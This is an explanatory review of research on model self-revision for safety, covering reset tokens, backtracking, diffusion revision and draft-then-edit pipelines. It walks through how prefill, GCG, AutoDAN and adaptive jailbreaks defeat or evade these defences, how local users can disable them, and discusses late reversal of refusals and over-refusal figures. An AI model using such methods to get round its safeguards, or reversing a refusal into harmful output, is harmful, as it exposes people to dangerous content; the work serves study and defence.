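# Does letting a model edit its own output mid-generation help or hurt safety?

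## What does it mean for a model to edit its own output mid-generation?

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a short word or a piece of a longer one. Most models write one token at a time, from left to right, and do not change a token after writing it. Researchers call these models autoregressive. Some newer systems can discard a half-written answer and start again, delete a sentence, change words that had seemed final, or check a draft before the user sees any of it. Revision here means that a model changes or withdraws text it has already produced, before the answer is final.

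Safety researchers took up the idea because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests still tends to keep going once it has begun to answer one.

### Writing one token at a time

Given a prompt $x$, an autoregressive model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The system picks one, appends it to the text, and feeds the longer text back in. The probability of a whole answer $y$ is the product of these steps:

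$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before position $t$. The loop never removes a token. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) describes this limit as true of text generation almost by definition.

A bad token therefore does harm both as part of the answer and as an input to every later prediction. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) call the resulting tendency autoregressive consistency. Under their definition, the next token becomes nearly certain once a text is far enough along: for any small $\epsilon$, there is a position after which the model assigns the next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$.

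Real prose is less predictable than that. Lyu and colleagues took 256 harmful instructions, each with one refusal and one harmful answer, and measured how strongly two base models (models without safety training) predicted each next token. For both refusals and harmful answers, the probabilities climbed steeply after the first few positions and then levelled off. They did not approach 1, and the paper treats its definition as an idealisation, since even 0.5 is high for one exact token when many wordings would do equally well.

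### Refusals and the ways around them

*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) uses "safety alignment" to mean training a model to recognise harmful requests and refuse them. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a jailbreak as disguising a malicious request so that it gets past the model's safety training.

Some jailbreaks change the user's message, rewording it or adding odd strings of characters until the model complies. Others tamper with the model's reply. In a forced opening, which most papers call prefilling, the attacker writes the first words of the reply ("Sure, here is") and the model continues from there. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* also lists ordinary uses for prefilling, such as forcing a particular data format or skipping a chatty introduction. But starting with the Claude 4.6 models, the company's interface rejects requests that end with a partial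 answer for the model to continue.

No such gate protects open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) tested more than 20 forced-opening strategies and found the approach effective against all the major current open-weight models. Some reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, resisted generic openings but not tailored ones.

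Researchers usually report such results as an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which the attack gets an answer that a judge rates as harmful. The judge is often another model. For instance, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) uses 330 harmful instructions from the HEx-PHI benchmark, with GPT-4 as the judge.

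A low rate means little by itself, since a model that refuses everything would score zero. A second measure, over-refusal, therefore counts refusals of harmless requests. Improving one measure can worsen the other. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model refused malicious cyber requests in the company's coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also over-refused more often. Anthropic also reported that Sonnet 5 was slightly more susceptible to forced openings.

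### Why safety training is often shallow

Forced openings work so well, Qi and colleagues argued, because safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. They named the problem shallow safety alignment. The idea is easiest to see in an extreme case. Split a harmful answer $h$ into its first token $h_1$ and the rest, $h_{>1}$:

$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x) \times p(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

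Training can drive this product to zero by reducing only the first factor. The model will then look perfectly safe in an ordinary test, even if the second factor is still 1. But an attacker who supplies $h_1$ by hand removes the first factor, which is the only one that training changed.

Real models are close to this picture. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model from Meta, began its answers to the HEx-PHI requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The matching base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When Qi and colleagues forced that base model to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%.

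Qi and colleagues then looked at where the safety-trained and base models differ. They fed both models the same harmful answers and compared their next-token distributions at each position using KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The gap was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Consistent with this, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to produce harmful text in 42.1% of cases when its response was forced to begin with five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0% when it was forced to begin with forty.

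Part of the explanation is that people who write example answers for training do not write ones that start out harmful and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded or penalised for answers it has generated itself, does not make up for this. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never generates a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalised for what comes after one.

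Lyu and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation based on how training works. After "I cannot fulfill", the base model already predicts the rest of a refusal fairly well. Training adjusts a model most where its predictions are poor, so it mostly changes predictions for the words that start the refusal and leaves those at later positions roughly as they were. The formal proof relies on the near-certainty in their definition, which real text only approximates, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

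Qi and colleagues measured Llama-2 and early Gemma models, which are now old, but the general finding has lasted. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) treats shallow alignment in current models as known and builds a defence around it. Forced openings also succeed against newer open-weight models, which fits the same account but does not by itself show that safety training in those models affects only the first few tokens.

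### Four kinds of revision

Suppose a user asks for a cake recipe for a guest who cannot eat nuts. The model writes the tin size, the oven temperature and quantities of flour and sugar, and then writes "Fold in the ground almonds." An ordinary autoregressive model cannot go back and change that sentence. A system could do better in four ways.

In Zhang and colleagues' design, the model learns to emit a **reset token** when its partial answer has gone wrong, and then writes a new answer from the beginning. The system deletes everything up to and including the token before it returns the result. The cook gets a complete nut-free recipe and never learns about the almonds. The model also has to rewrite the tin size and oven temperature, which were fine.

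**Partial backtracking** avoids that waste by deleting only a recent stretch of text. In *BSAFE*, Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that writes pages of good code and one offensive comment. Their model marks the fault with a special token, repeats the bad passage, and then writes a replacement. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that drops the repetition. The model instead emits one token for the type of violation and another for the number of tokens to delete. In the cake recipe, partial backtracking deletes the sentence about almonds, keeps the text about flour and sugar, and continues with "Fold in the semolina."

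**Diffusion revision** happens in a different kind of model, the diffusion language model, which starts from masked or random tokens and fills in or corrects many positions over repeated steps. Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* describes one, DiffusionGemma, which starts each block of text as a "canvas" of 256 random tokens and evaluates every position using all the others. "Almonds" might appear in the recipe at an early step. As the surrounding words come to describe a nut-free cake, the probability of "almonds" falls below a threshold, the system replaces it with a new random token, and a later step puts "semolina" there. The model can revise any position until the block is final. It then adds the block to its context and starts another canvas.

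A provisional prediction is the model's guess for a position at one step. A committed token is one the model has written into the text and uses as context for later steps. Diffusion models routinely change their provisional predictions, but only some can change committed tokens. Earlier masked models start from blanks and can't change a word once it has filled one.

In a **draft-then-edit pipeline**, the model writes a full or outlined draft, checks it, and then answers. The model that Cao and colleagues trained first summarises the answer it would naturally give, then compares the summary with a safety policy, and then either answers or refuses. For the cake, the summary might read "sponge with ground almonds". The model would notice the nuts when it checked the summary, and the cook would get a recipe that used semolina from the start. Drafting first helps because a cleverly disguised request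 can look innocent until someone tries to answer it.

The table describes the designs of Zhang and colleagues, Sel and colleagues (2026), DiffusionGemma, and Cao and colleagues. Other versions of each kind differ in details.

| Kind of revision | What triggers it | What the system removes | Does the removed text stay in the model's context? | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset token | The model emits a special token | The whole answer so far | Yes | Only the text after the token |
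| Partial backtracking | The model emits a violation type and a number of tokens | That many of the most recent tokens | Yes | The part before the deletion, joined to the new continuation |
| Diffusion revision | A token's probability falls as the text around it changes | Individual tokens anywhere in the current block | Not as text, though a trace of earlier predictions carries over | The finished block, unless the interface displays the canvas as it changes |
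| Draft-then-edit | The check that follows the draft | The draft and the check | Yes | Only the final answer |

An autoregressive model with a reset token or a backtracking command deletes nothing from its context. It keeps appending tokens, some of which serve as instructions to the surrounding software, which filters what the user receives. Sel and colleagues state that the model does not return to an earlier internal state. A small buffer in the output stream gives the software time to cut the unwanted words. The mention of almonds is still in the context when the model writes the semolina sentence. Zhang and colleagues count this as a possible advantage, because having the bad text in context may help the model write a safer replacement.

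DiffusionGemma changes the working text itself, but a discarded word can still have some influence on its replacement. This is because the model passes a condensed record of its previous predictions into each new step, a technique Google calls self-conditioning.

### Editing is not the same as adding a correction

A model can also correct an answer without deleting any of it. After the sentence about almonds, it could write, "Correction: leave the almonds out, since your guest cannot eat nuts." The user then reads both the mistake and the correction. Any autoregressive model can do this, because it only requires writing more text.

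The literature does not always distinguish deleting harmful output from changing course after it. Qi and colleagues proposed training on what they call safety recovery examples, in which a harmful answer runs for some tokens and then breaks off into a refusal. Sel and colleagues describe this as a resetting method, although the harmful beginning is never deleted. Zhang and colleagues make the distinction more carefully, contrasting their reset token with earlier work that trained models to "course-correct" after an unsafe response.

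The difference between deleting text and adding a correction matters more for some texts than for others. If a recipe contains a mistake, a correction at the end works just as well for a cook who reads the whole recipe first. But an insult has already done harm by the time the model apologizes, and dangerous instructions remain usable even if the model disowns them. When an attacker forces the model to begin with a short opening the attacker wrote, deleting that opening matters less than stopping, because the attacker learns nothing from seeing those words again.

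Revision may allow recovery, in which a model replaces a harmful partial answer with a safe final one, even when someone else forced the harmful start. The same ability may also lead to late reversal, where the model takes back a refusal and ends with the harmful answer it had refused to give.

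## When does the ability to revise lower the chance of a harmful answer?

Revision lowers the chance of a harmful answer if it corrects bad starts more often than it spoils good ones. That depends on how well the model revises and on how many bad starts it makes. A simple mathematical model with three numbers makes this condition exact, but it is only an illustration, and real systems are more complicated.

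Let $p$ be the chance that the partial answer is harmful when the system could revise it. Let $r$ be the recovery rate, measured among harmful starts only, and $v$ the late-reversal rate, measured among safe starts only. Assume that without revision an answer ends as it began, so the harmful share is simply $p$. After one revision it becomes

$$h_1 = p(1-r) + (1-p)v$$

The first term counts harmful starts that revision fails to fix, and the second counts safe starts that revision makes harmful. Revision helps only if $h_1$ is below $p$, which simplifies to $pr > (1-p)v$.

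### One revision

Suppose a model receives 1,000 harmful requests and starts a harmful answer to 5% of them. Revision repairs 70% of those 50 answers, or 35. The other 950 answers start out safe. If revision turns 35 of those harmful, it has no net effect, so the break-even late-reversal rate $v$ is 35/950, or about 3.7%. A $v$ of 1% would cut the harmful share from 5% to 2.45%, while a $v$ of 5% would raise it to 6.25%.

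Now suppose a strong attack makes 850 of 1,000 answers start out harmful, and the model recovers from 97% of those, or about 825. Revision lowers the number of harmful answers here whatever the late-reversal rate, because even if it made all 150 initially safe answers harmful, the total would be about 175 instead of 850.

So the less often a model starts badly, the fewer safe starts revision can spoil before it does more harm than good. With $p$ at 0.1% and $r$ still at 70%, the break-even $v$ is 0.07%, or seven safe starts in ten thousand. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives the same condition for tasks with right and wrong answers, and notes that it limits even a reviser that fixes every wrong answer. If 95% of answers start out right, such a reviser does net damage once it ruins more than one right answer in 19.

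Real measurements show the same effect. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 open-weight models reconsider their answers without any new information. Two Llama models each corrected 35.0% of their wrong answers. The 70-billion-parameter model, which was answering yes/no questions about short texts, changed only 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones but still lost 1.1 points of accuracy, because 89% of its original answers were right. The 8-billion-parameter model, which was solving school maths problems, changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones but gained 25.5 points, because only 17% of its original answers were right. These figures measure correctness, and a refusal may be easier or harder to overturn than a maths answer, so they support the arithmetic but don't give a value of $v$ for safety.

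With a reset token, each rate is the product of two probabilities. A late reversal happens when the model resets after a safe start and then writes something harmful. If it resets after 20% of safe starts and 5% of the rewrites are harmful, the late-reversal rate $v$ is 1%. Needless resets therefore mostly waste time, provided the second attempt is reliably safe.

### Many revisions

If the model keeps revising with the same $r$ and $v$, the harmful share $h_t$ after $t$ rounds follows

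$$h_{t+1} = h_t(1-r) + (1-h_t)v$$

The share stops changing when as many answers leave the harmful group as enter it, that is, when $hr = (1-h)v$. Solving for $h$ gives the long-run share $h^* = v/(v+r)$. The full path is

$$h_t = h^* + (1-r-v)^t\,(p-h^*)$$

The starting point $p$ appears only in the last term, which shrinks towards zero when $r+v$ is between 0 and 1. If $v$ is 1% and $r$ is 30%, the long-run share is 1/31, or about 3.2%, and each round closes 31% of the remaining gap.

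| Harmful share at the start | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.7% | 2.9% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 3.5% | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| 85% | 59.7% | 16.0% | 5.2% | 3.3% |

Unlimited revision removes both the damage from a harmful start and the benefit of a safe one. After 20 rounds, the attack that produced 85% harmful answers has almost no effect, but the model that began with 1% harmful answers now gives more than three times as many.

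Yang, Zhang and colleagues derived the equivalent result for accuracy in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025). They tested it by setting the initial share of correct answers at values from 0% to 100%, and Llama3-8B-Instruct's accuracy converged to the same level each time.

Long-run drift matters little for the reset token, which Zhang and colleagues designed for use at most once per answer. It matters more for diffusion models and pipelines that loop, which can limit it by stopping early or trying to leave safe answers unchanged. If they never turn a safe answer into a harmful one, $v$ is zero and the harmful share is $p(1-r)^t$, which falls towards zero. *A Fragile Guardrail* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) similarly assumes that the probability of unsafe text in diffusion models shrinks by some fraction at every step.

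Yang and colleagues simulated an ideal checker, which knew the right answers and stopped the revising as soon as the model produced one, and accuracy rose towards 100%. Real checkers are less reliable. Zhang's self-correction study trained classifiers to choose which answers a model should revise. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on yes/no questions fell from 80.8% to 72.3% when it revised every answer, but rose to 86.0% when it revised only those the classifier chose. On a set of causal-reasoning problems, Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy rose from 56.1% to 83.7% when it revised every answer, but stayed at 56.1% with the classifier.

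### Why real rates do not stay fixed

The long-run formula holds only if $r$ and $v$ are the same in every round. Yang and colleagues found them nearly constant for Llama3-8B-Instruct, but their procedure showed the model only its latest answer. A model with a reset token or a backtracking command still has the withdrawn text in its context, so its second revision happens under different conditions from its first. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models got worse over successive rounds at recognising correct answers still in the loop, which gives some reason to expect $v$ to rise. Recovery may also become harder, since the bad answers that survive one revision are probably the ones the model has most trouble recognising.

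*Think Twice, Generate Once* (2025) reports that attack success fell almost steadily as the number of self-reflection rounds rose from one to eight. The simple model predicts such a decline whenever the starting share is above $v/(v+r)$, so $v$ could still be well above zero.

Rates also vary with the prompt. In *Self-ReSET*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models to recover from their own unsafe chains of thought. Two of the trained models gave safe answers to 91.3% and 94.6% of the prompts in one set of jailbreaks. But those models recovered only 23.5% and 37% of the time when they were started from reasoning that gradually played down the severity of the request. The original models never recovered from those starts, so the training helped, but an $r$ measured on obvious cases would badly overstate recovery on subtle ones.

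The wording of the instruction to revise matters too. Zhang's self-correction study tried five wordings on 11 models, starting from identical first answers. All five lowered average accuracy on the yes/no questions, and the more forceful instructions to switch increased spoiled answers more than repaired ones. Reitich concludes that such rates depend on the procedure, tasks and inputs, and are not fixed properties of a model. In safety, the attacker writes some of those inputs. A study by He and colleagues found that most attacks on a diffusion model became less successful over its refinement steps, but the ReNeLLM attack stayed effective throughout.

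Finally, the model gives all harmful answers equal weight. If a typical late reversal did three times as much damage as a typical recovery prevented, the break-even $v$ in the first example would drop from 3.7% to about 1.2%.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test compares the same model with and without revision, because training a model to revise can also improve its first attempt. A comparison with an older model mixes the two effects. *Think-Reflect-Revise* (2025) notes this problem and judges one vision-language model's answers before and after its reflection stage. Under a jailbreak, the average share of safe answers rose from below 40% to over 90%. The closest equivalent for a reset token is to keep the trained weights and suppress the token, as Zhang and colleagues did in one experiment.

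Researchers also need to report both $r$ and $v$, because they can't be worked out from before-and-after totals. In *Think-Reflect-Revise*, the share of safe answers rose from about 40% to about 90%. Revision could have produced that rise by fixing every harmful draft while turning a quarter of the safe ones harmful. Reitich gives a similar example from published results for GPT-4, which went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after one round of self-correction. The model may have fixed all nine wrong answers and ruined 17 right ones, or fixed none and ruined eight.

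The reset-token results have the same gap. On plain harmful requests, Zhang and colleagues' Llama models gave harmful answers 5.2% of the time without the token and 1.5% with it. If both models started badly at the same rate, this drop fits either a 71% recovery rate with no late reversals ($v = 0$) or an 89% recovery rate with $v = 1\%$. To tell these apart, researchers have to record each prompt's outcome before and after revision, using the same judge.

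Safety researchers can collect such records. *TAF-MED* (2026) followed 4,000 conversations in which users said they planned to treat their own medical problems. Of the 2,915 that began with a safe answer, 61.4% later turned unsafe, and 495 of the 2,521 that were unsafe at the second turn were safe again at the third. The users' follow-up messages caused these changes, so the figures don't estimate $v$ for a model editing its own text. But they do show that a model can start safely more often than another and still be less likely to stay safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an unsafe first answer less often than GPT-5.4 Mini (25.8% against 33.8%), but far more of its conversations that began safely later turned unsafe (96.2% against 70.9%).

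The same test should also measure over-refusal, because a model that refused every request would get ideal values of both $r$ and $v$. In the *Self-ReSET* experiments, two models trained with different methods gave safe answers to 97.5% and 98.1% of one set of plainly harmful requests. But on XSTest, a benchmark for exaggerated caution, the first model complied with 96.4% of harmless requests and the second with 73.6%.

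### What the attacker controls

Finally, a test must state what the attacker can do, because each added capability changes the three numbers differently.

| Who is asking | What they control | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary user | A plain request | $p$ is usually low, so even a small $v$ matters |
| Someone who controls only the prompt | The wording, including disguises and strings of odd characters | Raises $p$, and may lower $r$ or raise $v$ because the prompt stays in view during revision |
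| Someone who can supply part of the answer | The prompt and a forced opening | Raises $p$ directly, while the system's revision still works |
| Someone who runs the decoding | Every step of generation | Can switch revision off, which makes $r$ zero |

Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker who had the model's weights and knew about the reset token, but had to use an interface that removed the token from prompts and gave no access to its probability. Such an attacker can search for an effective prompt on a private copy, but controls only the prompt's wording when attacking the real service. The length of a forced opening also matters. *J-Anchor* (2026) distinguishes short stock phrases from "deep" openings that contain several sentences or part of an answer, and a model might recover well from one kind and badly from the other.

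Anyone who downloads an open-weight model controls the decoding. Struppek and colleagues point out that local users can disable outside filters. They can also forbid the reset token, skip the checking stage of a pipeline, or read the draft before the model withdraws it. In a diffusion model, they can alter the predictions between steps or restrict which positions the model may change. So a recovery rate measured through a company's interface does not apply to these users.

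Results should also state the number of attempts, because a persistent attacker needs only one success. Struppek and colleagues tried each request 115 times, using five versions of each of 23 strategies, and counted the attack as successful if any try worked. For comparison, they also made each request 115 times without a forced opening, and an updated version of DeepSeek-R1 still gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests.

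## How well does a reset token work?

In the experiments that introduced it, the reset token stopped almost all forced openings but was much less effective against jailbreaks written into the prompt. Zhang and colleagues, at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, proposed the method in September 2024. They hypothesised that a model can recognise harmful text after writing some of it more easily than it can predict the harm from the request. Safety training can't cover every disguise, and attackers had already got past GPT-4's training by encoding requests or translating them into Zulu. But a disguised request only succeeds if the model writes a harmful answer, and the model can react to that answer as it writes.

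### Teaching a model to reset

Each training example has a request $x$, a safe answer $y^+$ and an unsafe answer $y^-$. Ordinary fine-tuning discards the unsafe answers, because a model that imitated them would become less safe. Zhang and colleagues use the beginning of each unsafe answer, cutting it at random points until Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier from Meta, flags the fragment $u^-$ as unsafe. The fragment contains a recognisable problem, and a model that resets there doesn't have to write the whole harmful answer first.

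Training has two stages. In the supervised stage the model learns to imitate examples. With $R$ standing for the reset token, it minimises the average of

$$L = -\log p(R\,y^+ \mid x, u^-) - \log p(y^+ \mid x)$$

The first term teaches the model to reset after an unsafe beginning and write the safe answer. The second is ordinary training on safe answers. The unsafe beginning, $u^-$, appears only to the right of the bar, as a given, so the model learns what to do after it without learning to write it.

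The second stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to the same request. If $a$ is the preferred answer and $b$ the rejected one, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p(a \mid x)}{p_0(a \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{p(b \mid x)}{p_0(b \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $p_0$ is the model before this stage, $\beta$ is a constant that limits how far training moves the model from $p_0$, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as $a$ gains probability relative to $b$.

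Zhang and colleagues built two kinds of pair and mentioned a third that they did not try. Their example is a user who asks where to hide cocaine at work.

| Situation | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Used in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer starts unsafe | Starts to suggest a hiding place, resets, refuses | Suggests a hiding place | Yes |
| The answer starts safe | Refuses | Starts to refuse, resets, suggests a hiding place | Yes |
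| The answer starts safe | Refuses | Starts to refuse, resets, refuses again | No |

The second pair is a direct penalty on late reversal: it teaches the model not to leave a refusal for a harmful answer.

Both answers in a pair start with the same words $u$, so the probability of each is $p(u \mid x)$ times the probability of the rest. $p(u \mid x)$ cancels when the loss subtracts one answer's log probability from the other's, and $p_0(u \mid x)$ cancels in the same way. The first pair therefore doesn't directly reward the model for writing unsafe beginnings so that it can take them back, which is a risk of favoring answers that start badly.

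The algebra also reveals a gap. After a safe beginning $u^+$, the probability of the rejected answer in the second pair is

$$p(R \mid x, u^+) \times p(y^- \mid x, u^+, R)$$

Training can shrink this product by making either the reset or the harmful text after it less likely. Because the harmful answer has many tokens and the reset is only one, much of the change can come from making the harmful text less likely. A model trained this way could keep resetting after good refusals, as long as it then refused again. Only the unused third pair would directly penalise those resets.

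### Results on plain harmful requests

Zhang and colleagues started from the base versions of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B because Meta and Google had already given the chat versions safety training. They used 12,260 pairs of general-purpose answers and only 1,367 safety pairs, because an even split in early trials had made the models much less helpful without making them meaningfully safer. They trained the comparison models on the same data in the same two stages, but without a reset token.

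The test consisted of 1,033 harmful requests from four public benchmarks, with Llama Guard 2 as the judge.

| Training | Llama: harmful answers | Llama: resets | Gemma: harmful answers | Gemma: resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, no reset token | 5.3% | – | 10.6% | – |
| Supervised, with reset token | 4.8% | 0.2% | 9.0% | 2.4% |
| Supervised and preference, no reset token | 5.2% | – | 10.8% | – |
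| Supervised and preference, with reset token | 1.5% | 49.9% | 6.1% | 60.6% |

With both stages, Llama's rate of harmful answers was 5.2% without the reset token (about 54 answers) and 1.5% with it (about 15). The paper's abstract gives Llama's starting rate as 6.1%, which does not match its results table. Gemma's rate fell from 10.8% to 6.1%. It improved on three of the four benchmarks and got slightly worse on the fourth, from 5 harmful answers out of 100 to 8.

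Preference training made most of the difference because the supervised models hardly ever reset. The supervised Llama reset on only 0.2% of requests, or about two in the whole test. Supervised training only shows the model examples of resetting, while preference training directly compares resetting with continuing. The supervised Llama had learned to reset to some extent, since it did so 66.7% of the time when someone else forced a harmful opening on it, but it almost never reset after text it had written itself.

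One weakness of the test is that the same classifier, Llama Guard 2, filtered the safety data, chose the unsafe beginnings, and judged the final answers. The comparison models were trained on the same filtered data, so the filtering gave the reset models no advantage. But the reset models also learned to reset at points that Llama Guard 2 would flag, so the gap might be smaller with a different judge.

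To separate the effect of resetting from that of the training, Zhang and colleagues lowered the reset token's score by 20 before the model's scores were converted to probabilities, which divides the odds of a reset by almost 500 million. The trained Llama's rate of harmful answers then about doubled to roughly 3%, still below the comparison model's 5.2%. This is probably because the first kind of preference pair also trains the model not to continue a harmful answer, which helps even when it can't reset.

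This changes the estimate of the recovery rate $r$. If 3% of answers would have been harmful without a reset and 1.5% were harmful with one, $r$ was about 50% if no refusals turned harmful, or about 82% if the late-reversal rate $v$ was 1%. On these requests, $v$ cannot have been much above 1.5%, because only 1.5% of all final answers were harmful. The estimate of $r$ is rough because it is based on a drop from about 30 harmful answers to about 15.

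These tests used greedy decoding, in which the system always picks the most probable token. Many real systems instead pick tokens at random according to their probabilities. Picking this way raised the comparison models' share of harmful answers from 5.2% to 14.4% for Llama and from 10.8% to 25.2% for Gemma. With the reset token, the share rose only from 1.5% to 2.8% for Llama and from 6.1% to 7.6% for Gemma. Even when Zhang and colleagues let each comparison model answer twice and kept the safer answer, it did worse than the reset model answering once.

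An attacker who repeats a request is more likely to get a harmful answer. When each request was sent ten times, the comparison Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 66% of requests, and the reset Llama to 16%. For Gemma the figures were over 80% and 39%. If every attempt had the same 2.8% chance of failure, the reset Llama would have given a harmful answer to about 25% of requests in ten tries, because $1 - 0.972^{10} \approx 0.25$. The actual figure was 16%, which implies that the model fails repeatedly on certain requests.

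### Forced openings and optimised attacks

Zhang and colleagues also tried four attacks. One was a plain forced opening. The other three use automated search to find prompt wording that makes a harmful answer likely. GCG adds strings that usually look like gibberish, and AutoDAN produces long, readable prompts in the style of handwritten jailbreaks. The fourth, an adaptive attack designed for this study, extends GCG by also searching for strings that make a reset unlikely at every point in the answer. It used up to an hour on one high-end chip per request, about four times the usual amount of computing.

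| Attack | Model | Success without reset token | Success with reset token | Reset rate | Resets that still ended in a harmful answer (possible range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced opening | Llama | 85.0% | 2.6% | 98.9% | 2–3% |
| AutoDAN | Llama | 84.0% | 37.0% | 84.5% | 25–44% |
| GCG | Llama | 62.5% | 16.5% | 69.0% | 0–24% |
| Adaptive | Llama | 73.0% | 21.0% | 36.5% | 0–58% |
| Forced opening | Gemma | 50.4% | 11.6% | 92.7% | 5–13% |
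| AutoDAN | Gemma | 82.0% | 60.0% | 23.5% | 0–100% |
| GCG | Gemma | 77.0% | 32.0% | 53.0% | 0–60% |
| Adaptive | Gemma | 82.0% | 27.5% | 34.5% | 0–80% |

The reset token lowered every attack's success rate, although neither model had trained against any of these attacks. The largest drop was for forced openings on Llama, from 85.0% to 2.6%. Preference training was again necessary. After the supervised stage alone, AutoDAN still succeeded on 81.0% of requests to Llama, which reset only 5.0% of the time.

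The last column does not come from the paper, but the two columns before it determine the range. Take AutoDAN on Llama, which Zhang and colleagues ran on 200 requests. The model reset in 84.5% of its answers, or 169, so 31 answers contained no reset. The judge found 37%, or 74, harmful. Even if all 31 answers without a reset were harmful, another 43 harmful answers must have come after a reset. In general,

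$$P(\text{reset and harmful}) \ge P(\text{reset}) + P(\text{harmful}) - 1$$

which gives $0.845 + 0.37 - 1 = 0.215$. At least 21.5% of all the answers were therefore harmful despite a reset, and that is at least a quarter of the answers that contained one. The true number is higher if some of the 31 answers without a reset were safe.

This conflicts with the paper's statement that what the model writes after a reset is "almost always safe". The statement holds for the plain requests it refers to. Llama reset on 49.9% of them and gave harmful answers to 1.5%, so at most 3% of its resets were followed by a harmful answer. The statement also holds for forced openings on Llama. It does not hold for AutoDAN, unless the judge misclassified dozens of refusals as harmful answers.

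The difference probably comes from what remains after a reset. A forced opening is part of the answer, so a reset discards it and the model starts again from a plain harmful request, which it usually refuses. An AutoDAN prompt is part of the request, so it stays in place and can mislead the model again on the second attempt. Zhang and colleagues suggest a similar reason why GCG worked better than a forced opening against the reset models. They think GCG's odd string itself puts the model in an unfamiliar state.

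Under the AutoDAN attack, 60% of Gemma's answers were harmful but only 23.5% contained a reset, so at least 36.5% were harmful with no reset. Gemma's main weakness was failing to reset, whereas Llama usually reset but often wrote another harmful answer.

A simple fix for Llama, which the paper mentions in a footnote, is for the service to discard the second attempt and return a standard refusal whenever the model resets. AutoDAN could then succeed only when the model didn't reset, which would cut its success rate from 37% to at most 15.5%. The same rule would leave Gemma's rate at 36.5% or more. It would also turn any reset on a harmless request into a refusal.

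The adaptive attack was designed on the assumption that everything after a reset is safe, so it tries to prevent resets. The AutoDAN result shows that an attacker can instead let the model reset and still get a harmful second answer. AutoDAN beat the adaptive attack on both models even though it doesn't target the second answer, and a search that did would probably do better still. The adaptive results are therefore not a worst case. Zhang and colleagues conclude that all the models they tested are far from adequately robust to jailbreaks.

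### Delay and needless resets

When the model resets, it discards what it has written so far, so the user waits longer for an answer. On the harmful test requests, the first word of the final answer arrived about a second later on average, and the system produced about 12% fewer useful tokens per second. On ordinary requests, resets were rare, so the delay was small and output per second hardly changed.

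More than nine in ten of Llama's resets on harmful requests were unnecessary, because the original answer would have ended safely anyway. Llama reset on 49.9% of these requests, but it gave harmful answers to only about 3% of them when resets were almost entirely disabled. In one of the paper's sample answers, the model begins with "I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Dave", calls identity theft a serious crime, and ends the conversation. It then resets and refuses again. The missing third kind of preference pair would have discouraged this behaviour.

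A provider can reduce the waste from needless resets without retraining the model. Lowering the reset token's score by 5 removed most of the delay and lost output, while safety stayed about the same. This suggests the model gave the reset token a lower probability when a reset was needless than when it was useful.

There is less evidence on harmless requests. On MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, Llama's score rose from 6.68 to 7.12 with the reset token and Gemma's fell from 5.20 to 4.96. Both models reset very rarely, if at all, in tests unrelated to safety. But MT-Bench consists of tasks such as writing and mathematics, so it does not test whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, where a model trained to reset is most likely to make mistakes.

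A reset also wastes more work when it discards more text. The safety tests mostly penalize bad beginnings, which are short, so the results barely reflect the waste that partial backtracking is meant to avoid.

### Why outsiders must not control the token

All of these results assume that only the model can produce a reset. Zhang and colleagues treat the token as privileged, like the hidden markers for the start and end of a text, so users cannot write it or change its probability. Sel and colleagues make the same assumption for their backtracking tokens in BSAFE.

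An outsider who could suppress the token would turn off the defence. In the experiment with the lowered score, this roughly doubled the number of harmful answers to plain requests. The damage would probably be much greater under a forced opening, where Llama relied on a reset in 98.9% of cases. An outsider who could write the token could pass off their own text as the model's second attempt. The model is designed for at most one reset per answer, so it might not reset again.

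The assumption is realistic for a hosted service that filters its inputs, including any forced openings it accepts, but it does not hold when people run the model themselves. Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction for a related method in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*. Their model marks harmful text with a special token but does not start again. The provider must be able to read the token's probability and filter the answer before the user gets it. They exclude attackers who have the model's weights, because a harmful answer is just as useful to those attackers when it is flagged.

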